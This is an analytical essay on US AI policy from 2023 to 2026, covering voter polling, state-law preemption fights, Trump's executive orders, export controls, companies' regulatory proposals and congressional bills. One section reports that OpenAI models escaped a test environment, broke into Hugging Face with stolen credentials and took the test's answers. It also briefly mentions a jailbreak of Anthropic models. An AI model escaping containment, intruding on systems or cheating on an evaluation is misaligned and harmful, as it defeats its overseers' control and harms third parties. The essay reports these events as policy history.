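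The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked parents to choose among worries. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 38 per cent of parents who were registered voters worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects. Between 47 and 51 per cent worried about health, crime and the quality of education, and 21 per cent about climate change. AI was a concern for many of these parents, but it ranked below health, crime and education, and the question was about jobs rather than catastrophe.

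People also do less about AI than they say they will. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them a choice of petitions on AI and automation. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign one. When they got a link to the real petition at the end of the survey, about 3 per cent of the sample signed.

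Because AI ranks low as an issue, neither party has had to claim it as its own. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found in 2026 that 23 per cent of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 per cent trusted Republicans more. In the Annenberg survey, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue on which the survey compared the two, but it was far larger than the 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little about AI. AI looked much more partisan when the question named politicians than when it asked about policy.

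### Do party cues change opinions on AI?

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its voters about which side of an issue is theirs. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, traces the idea to the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that people rely on leaders and the media instead of working through complicated issues themselves. Cues are more likely to work when an issue is complex, when people know little about it, and when the leader's position is close to what they already believe.

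AI meets the first two conditions. Battiston and colleagues asked people to choose among three descriptions of how a language model works, and only 24 per cent picked the right one, fewer than would be expected from random guessing. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in three states. They attribute the early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established party cues. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before Trump made his promise, and shows that support for regulation rose among local officials, reaching a majority among Republicans.

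To test party cues directly, researchers would tell some Republicans that Trump opposed a safety rule, tell others nothing, and compare support for the rule in the two groups. The recent experiments all test something slightly different.

Battiston and colleagues had people read a made-up politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, while a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The experiment shows that a politician's argument can move opinion by a few points, but the statements dealt with jobs and named no party, so it doesn't show how much a party label would add.

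Toscano and Stone randomly assigned almost 6,200 people a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in several of the states surveyed in depth disliked such candidates. The researchers warn that people are bad at predicting their own votes. Their institute had also campaigned against overriding state laws. The experiment measured how an AI policy affects support for a candidate, not how a candidate's or party's backing affects support for the policy.

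*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people, some of whom first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning made the chatbot 28 per cent less persuasive. A partisan label can therefore damage trust in an AI product, as the charge of "woke AI" presumably did, but the experiment did not measure views on AI regulation.

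The older dispute over net neutrality, the equal treatment of internet traffic, offers a closer comparison. For *Preempting polarization*, researchers gave 851 Republicans the same information about net neutrality in different orders. Those who weighed the facts before learning their party's position donated 46 per cent more to a charity that opposed that position. But when the researchers repeated the study, they found no effect on donations.

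It remains unclear how far Republican leaders could turn their voters against AI safety rules. They had not done so by mid-2026, more than two years after Trump first attacked Biden's order. One possible reason is that most voters were not paying attention. Another is that Trump's attack conflicted with what many of his voters already believed. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2023 survey of about 3,000 Americans and as many Canadians. The largest group, 37.5 per cent, expected AI to enrich companies while replacing workers and harming consumers. Compared with people who thought AI would help workers do their jobs, the Americans in this group were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020 and to want AI taxed and regulated.

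### The populist right and the moratorium

Some Republicans spoke for those voters. Hawley said that AI worked "against the working man" and would install a rich and powerful elite. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attacked the technology companies from outside government. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes other populist conservatives who worried about chatbots that befriend children, the loneliness of young men and the decline of reading. Many religious conservatives saw AI as a kind of false god. They shared Vance's old suspicion of the large companies, but feared that a lack of regulation would help those companies, rather than regulation itself, as he had feared.

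The two camps clashed over preempting state AI laws. The ten-year moratorium that Amodei argued against was part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote on 22 May 2025. No Democrat voted for the bill, but this is poor evidence of a party split on AI because members were voting on the whole package. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and then a close ally of Trump, voted for it and later said she had not known it contained the moratorium.

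The Senate's budget rules allow only measures that affect federal money, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected. One of those groups, Common Sense Media, published a poll showing strong opposition among voters. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* reports that 95 per cent of Republicans in the poll worried about children seeing highly sexualised AI content. That concern is a good reason to keep state laws on children and chatbots, but it has little bearing on whether California should regulate frontier models.

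Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, held out for an exception to the moratorium. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version at the end of June, but she abandoned it a day later because she thought it still left children and artists unprotected. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

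The margin of the vote overstates how much senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed, and he went on trying to override state laws. The vote does show that so many Republicans had refused to support the moratorium that it could not pass, and its supporters then had no reason to be seen defending it.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed the idea. In early December Scalise conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, Bannon and other Trump supporters, AI safety advocates, and left-wingers such as Senator Bernie Sanders. It argues that Cruz and Scalise overreached by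 asking for preemption without a serious federal standard to replace the state laws.

After the administration failed twice in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety. State AI laws stayed in force despite the order. Trump was now making AI policy by executive order, which some conservatives had attacked Biden for doing.

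### Agreement to block and agreement to enact

Opponents of the moratorium Cruz backed had different reasons. Greene thought states had the right to make their own laws, a principle that would also count against a strong federal regulator. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians. Amodei wanted a national transparency standard for frontier developers, which could itself replace state laws. Senators can vote against a moratorium without agreeing on an alternative, but passing a law requires about 60 of them to prefer the same text to doing nothing.

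*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters also had little agreement on who should regulate AI, although eight in ten favoured developing it carefully in a December 2025 Fox News poll. In an AI Policy Institute poll, half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passed a federal law, and another fifth would let them continue indefinitely. Only 16 per cent of respondents, and 20 per cent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating it. Most of these voters opposed preemption while Congress did nothing, so many might accept it as part of a substantive federal law.

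Voters also agreed on some policies. About 80 per cent of Toscano and Stone's respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Around 70 per cent supported major fines if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist or went rogue and shut down a power plant, and support was generally as high or higher in the five Republican-leaning states they studied. Companies had fought similar liability in SB 1047.

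Some on the populist right went further. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed an open letter, which Kahn describes, urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Their proposal was close to the licensing Altman had requested three years earlier, and safety advocates had rarely tried to recruit them. They also had support among voters. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that month that only 13 per cent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. But the Republicans who ran the relevant committees and advised the White House mostly disagreed with Bannon.

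The blocking coalition helped frontier regulation in one way, by leaving the states free to act. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote. In December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, New York's governor signed the safety law written by Alex Bores.

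## What happened when the companies asked for regulation again in 2026?

At the start of 2026, the only binding safety rules written for American frontier developers were state laws, and Trump was trying to weaken them. By the end of June, his administration had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to limit its newest model to customers the government approved. The labs were asking for federal rules, as they had in 2023, but this time the officials they dealt with were alarmed by models that already existed.

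### Mythos and the order Trump called off

Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company held it back from general release. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the model changed minds in the White House. In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require new models to be proven safe before public release, "just like an FDA drug". Gary Marcus had offered the Senate the same comparison in 2023.

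The government already had a body that could do some of this work. CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. But its position was weak. The administration had dismissed one new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after a few days. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reports that CAISI then had to take down its announcement of the new agreements while the White House worked on the order.

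On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon for the signing of an order. It cancelled about three hours before the start, when some of them were already in the air. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and would do nothing to endanger America's lead.

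Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped persuade the White House, according to Semafor, and found allies in the vice president's office and on Hassett's own council. OpenAI supported the order, so the companies were divided in 2026. Musk had backed SB 1047, a much stricter measure, less than two years earlier.

The draft was very mild. Most of it directed federal agencies to improve their own computer defences. One section would have let a developer ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government access to it for up to 90 days before release. The section stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

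Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, accepted that even this had drawbacks. Ninety days is a long time in AI, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. A secret test would also let officials favour some companies over others. Frazier had an interest in the idea, since he and Dean Ball had proposed something similar, but he and Rozenshtein also made a testable prediction. They wrote on 26 May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise when a threat appeared and would probably overreach, which it did 17 days later.

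### The June 2026 order

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls it nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences: the review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the list of officials to consult.

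Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with shortening the review period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. He also pushed for the sentence ruling out licences, though the leaked draft already contained it. As far as the text shows, the calls in May delayed the order by twelve days and cut the review by up to sixty days.

The table compares the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), with the one Trump revoked.

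| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, with a clause ruling out compulsory licences |
| What developers share | Reports on training, security, ownership of weights and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | On a continuing basis, including during training | For up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
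| Main agency | Commerce Department | National Security Agency (NSA), with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those the NSA's director judges to have advanced cyber abilities |
| What the public can see | The threshold and the reporting rules, but not necessarily the reports | The order, but not the classified tests and threshold |

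The June order was weaker in law than Biden's reporting rules, but unlike them, it offered government testers a month with a model to look for dangers that its developer had missed or left out of a report. They would look only for cyber dangers, though. Biden's definition had also covered biological and other weapons and loss of control, which the June order's section on frontier models does not mention.

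Trump's order did not explicitly give CAISI a role, but it called for consulting the Commerce Secretary through NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether the government was reducing the centre's role.

The order fits Dean Ball's earlier argument about Republicans fairly well. It dealt with national security and left out civil rights, employment and bias, and a Republican president signed it. But Trump nearly didn't sign it, and he accepted only a review that companies could refuse.

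Sam Altman went to Washington that same week and asked members of Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval of AI models before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He also asked them to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and for hiring specialists in cybersecurity and biological weapons. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, talked afterwards about a "light touch". Altman's request was close to what OpenAI had sought in March 2025, but very different from the licences he had proposed in 2023.

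### Export controls and restricted launches

On 12 June the White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had taken security concerns to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models to comply. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 approved companies use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why.

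Then, in late June, the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners. No American company had launched a frontier model that way before. OpenAI announced a wide release in July after further negotiations, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

That statement kept the process formally voluntary. It also left companies worse off in one respect than under a licensing law, because they could not appeal a decision that officials denied making. An unnamed executive complained of "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Other executives at frontier labs said the improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. An adviser to several labs said they were "walking on eggshells", because a company that pressed the White House too hard for clear rules might face controls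 itself.

Altman had told Cruz a year earlier that approval requirements would be disastrous. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had waited for the government's consent anyway, though it had published no criteria and set no deadline. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework", through an order or a law.

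This explains much of the companies' renewed interest in regulation. In 2023 they asked for rules when there were none. In the summer of 2026 the alternative to clear rules was a series of private negotiations with officials who could stop a launch, and such rules would have helped the companies as well as the public.

### Three proposed regulators

Within about five weeks that summer, Dario Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for governing frontier models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* finds that all three wanted outsiders to test the models before release, and a body that could set standards and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. All three aimed at the few most capable models and wanted America to take the lead. But each man borrowed from a different existing regulator:

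- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It could block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI industry would pay for its version, which would begin with voluntary reviews and might later make them a condition of selling a model.
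- Altman's example was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models as leverage over them.

These differences matter more than Axios' headline suggests. Amodei's agency could have stopped a dangerous model in 2026. Hassabis's could have done so only after its reviews became compulsory, and Altman's would have needed agreement between governments. Altman was also lobbying Congress against federal approvals in June, so it is unclear how he thought an international body should enforce its certificates in the United States.

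Anthropic's proposal was a big change from March 2025, when it had asked for compulsory testing only if evidence of critical risks appeared. Mythos was the sort of evidence Anthropic had in mind, so the change was consistent with that condition.

Axios also raises the old worry of regulatory capture. Hassabis's design is the most vulnerable to capture, because the companies would pay for the body that judged them and would know far more about the models than anyone else on it. Federal oversight would help only if the overseers had their own experts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's design "excellent", although it was weaker than his own company's plan.

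### The Hugging Face breach and "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had escaped from a closed test environment. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes how the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were working on. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own experiment.

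Safety advocates had long warned about systems escaping their operators' control, and critics had called the danger theoretical. One can find the incident serious without believing that the models had hostile aims, because they did something that would be a crime for a person in order to complete a narrow task.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand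 or control.

They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later, rather than to pause now. A company that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, so each needs a way to check that the others have stopped too.

Unlike the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, they named a government and a task, which makes their statement better evidence of agreement. But they still endorsed no bill and made no promises for their employers. Building the tools would require little of the companies, and the hard question of when to use them would come later.

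Altman went further the next day, saying on a visit to Congress that he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026). Less than two months earlier, he had argued there against approvals. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a law could slow every lab without requiring a licence for each model. The more obvious explanation for the change is that OpenAI's own models had just broken into another company.

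### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 4 August officials presented the result to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and those present agreed to it. The administration then declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs its contents from people familiar with the meeting and from other reports.

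The framework apparently covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the finished product. During that time, even the developer's own employees would have limited access to it.

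Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials, seem to fall outside the framework. This helps companies that publish their weights avoid delays, but some of them feared that customers would come to prefer models the government had endorsed.

The NSA's tests should be kept secret, since a developer or an enemy who knew them could prepare for them. That does not justify keeping secret the definition of a covered model or the rights of a company under review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had helped organise the 2024 appeal for a permanent institute, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer, who had blamed Biden's order for politicising AI, now expected Trump's "behind-closed-doors" system to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's.

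The framework's review of nearly finished products also would not have caught the research system in the Hugging Face breach, because that system was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

### Trump's opposition and the September accord

Trump had accepted testing but did not want a law. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* reports his August remarks to Punchbowl News. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. Trump responded on 14 September that talk of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX".

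In the same post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Vance had explained such requests in 2024 by saying that the companies stood to gain, but Trump seems to have concluded that their request made no sense.

Two weeks later he met the heads of the companies and announced an accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, to bring in independent auditors, and to have a board committee review progress. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means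 of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

The accord closely resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023, but it also asks companies to hire an auditor and involve their boards. It has fewer signatories, and Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among them. Biden's officials had presented those commitments as a first step towards binding law, whereas Trump offered the accord as a substitute for it. Londono (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

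In early December the government added deadlines, negotiated by a body it calls the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

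CAISI also got a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If test results pass through the president's staff first, a company out of favour with the White House has reason to doubt that it will get a fair hearing, and the public has reason to distrust good results for companies the White House likes.

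### The bills and the midterm elections

In June, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws for three years. They were Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House task force in 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

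On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the same number Biden and Wiener had used. Developers would have had to manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that varied according to their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

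The bill also dealt with the problem Anthropic had faced in June. The government could restrict a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer could demand a quick hearing at which officials had to justify the order, and then go to court. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Breaking the rules on emergency orders could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

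In return, states would have lost the power to impose their own new duties on developers over catastrophic risks. Safety advocates were mostly pleased anyway. In endorsements published by Capitol Releases, one advocate who had disliked the June draft called the new bill the strongest safety proposal to date. Another asked Congress to leave state laws alone until their federal replacements were ready.

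The bill had three sponsors from each party and went to committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that House committees had approved eleven AI bills between the start of the summer and mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

The employees' warnings that month prompted more activity in Congress. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill. Three years after their licensing proposal, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to make companies build in a switch that would let a person turn a system off.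 Johnson sent the House home for six weeks without acting on any of these proposals.

The Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites an early count in which they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. AI doesn't seem to have decided the result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says the same, even though he expects the result to help efforts to regulate AI. He predicts that Congress will pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Hashim thinks members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's money.

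Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. On those figures, a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, compared with at least nine in 2023 and 2024. But as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim hopes the defeat will make Trump more willing to sign. That is possible, given how often Trump changed his approach in 2026, but a forecast of a strong law within months depends heavily on it.

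*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Two Democrats and a Republican | Government staff working inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
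| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

Schiff's bill is closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than anything else put before Congress since Hawley and Blumenthal's. The SAFE AI Act goes beyond anything Altman asked for. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. It would also let the regulator limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities. But most of it would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its greatest weakness.

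None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Republicans had wanted preemption more than anything else in a federal AI bill, and its removal may help explain why Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of his own bill. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. The bills have become stronger as Democrats have needed fewer Republican votes, but Democrats would need more Republican votes to override a Trump veto.

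### Did the lost years have a cost?

Saif Khan, who advised Biden's Commerce Department on technology, thought the confusion of June 2026 came from dismissing the risks earlier. There had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", he told Politico, so officials overcorrected. Asad Ramzanali, another former Biden official, said that Trump's attempt to set rules was right in the circumstances, "but we should never have been here".

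Khan overstated his case, since CAISI had carried out dozens of evaluations. But the centre had only $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Axios, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to fill its larger role under Trump's own AI Action Plan.

The 2024 bills would not have closed this gap, since neither authorised anything near that sum. A permanent institute might have found it easier to ask for more, but the 2026 shortage came mainly from budgets that Congress and the administration set later. Lack of money also doesn't explain why the June order left the centre out. The White House chose the NSA, which has plenty of hacking experts. If the first alarming model had been good at designing biological viruses instead, the missing years might have done much more harm.

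The dispute over Anthropic is better evidence of harm. Biden's order had required developers to report on whether people could get round a model's safeguards. About 17 months after Trump ended that requirement, Amazon raised the alarm, and the government and the companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Someone familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

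This is one anonymous opinion, but it is plausible. Officials who had seen many such reports would have known whether Anthropic's problem was unusual. But they could have learned this without a law. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the government access to their models since 2024, and CAISI could have worked out a scale with them if the White House had asked. The failure to pass a bill in 2024 mattered less here than what the administration did with the institute it inherited.

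Altman took a kinder view. The day after OpenAI announced the wide release of GPT-5.6, he called the review "a very productive process" and said both sides would learn from their first attempt. He may have meant it, but the officials he was talking about had just let his product go on sale and would review the next one. Dean Ball, who had written Trump's Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, told Politico that the government had "100 percent legitimate" concerns but was probably overreacting to them. Neither man denied that the process had been improvised. Ball's opinion is close to Khan's, except that Khan blames the overreaction on earlier neglect.

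Khan and Ramzanali had worked for Biden, so they could be expected to prefer his policies. Thierer's criticism is more persuasive because he had opposed Biden's order from the start and still expected something worse from Trump. The executives' complaint is also more persuasive, because investors in their industry had helped to elect Trump. The evidence supports the moderate claim that neglect in 2025 made the government's response in 2026 clumsier and more secretive, and caused two companies to lose weeks of sales. It does not show that any bill before Congress in 2024 would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and none of those bills required developers to contain their models.

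### What Mythos did that advocates had not

Safety advocates had spent three years on open letters, bills and meetings, and had polls showing that most Republican voters agreed with them. The Trump administration ended the reporting duty anyway. Then Anthropic built a model that could break into computer systems, and within weeks the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, was talking about the Food and Drug Administration. The president, the governing party and the advocates' arguments had not changed. Bannon and other Trump loyalists asked for compulsory testing that May, but only after Hassett had spoken.

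Policymakers also acted only on dangers that had just been demonstrated and did little about the others. Anthropic warned the White House in March 2025 that its models were getting better at helping with biological weapons, but no order followed. After Mythos, Trump signed an order about hacking. After OpenAI's models escaped, members of Congress turned to shutdown switches and internal testing.

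The earlier advocacy still had value. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos and the Hugging Face breach filled the problem stream, but they didn't supply policies. Outside audits, incident reports, the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and testing before release had all appeared in the orders, bills and agreements of 2023 and 2024. Legislators in 2026 could write detailed bills in a few months partly because others had already drafted and debated these measures.

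Leicht was right that another window for cooperation would open when the dangers became concrete. He had expected officials to turn then to bodies like the AI Safety Institute, but the White House turned to the NSA.

The second chance to regulate in 2026 disproves the strongest form of the missed-window claim, that 2023 and 2024 were the only chance. It doesn't disprove the weaker claim that a country does better to have its rules and testers ready before it needs them. Waiting for a demonstration of the danger worked tolerably well in 2026 because the demonstrations were survivable. Anthropic found out what Mythos could do before releasing it widely, and Hugging Face caught the intruders itself. If the first clear proof that a model can help make a biological weapon is an outbreak, any rules Congress passes in response will come too late for the people already infected.
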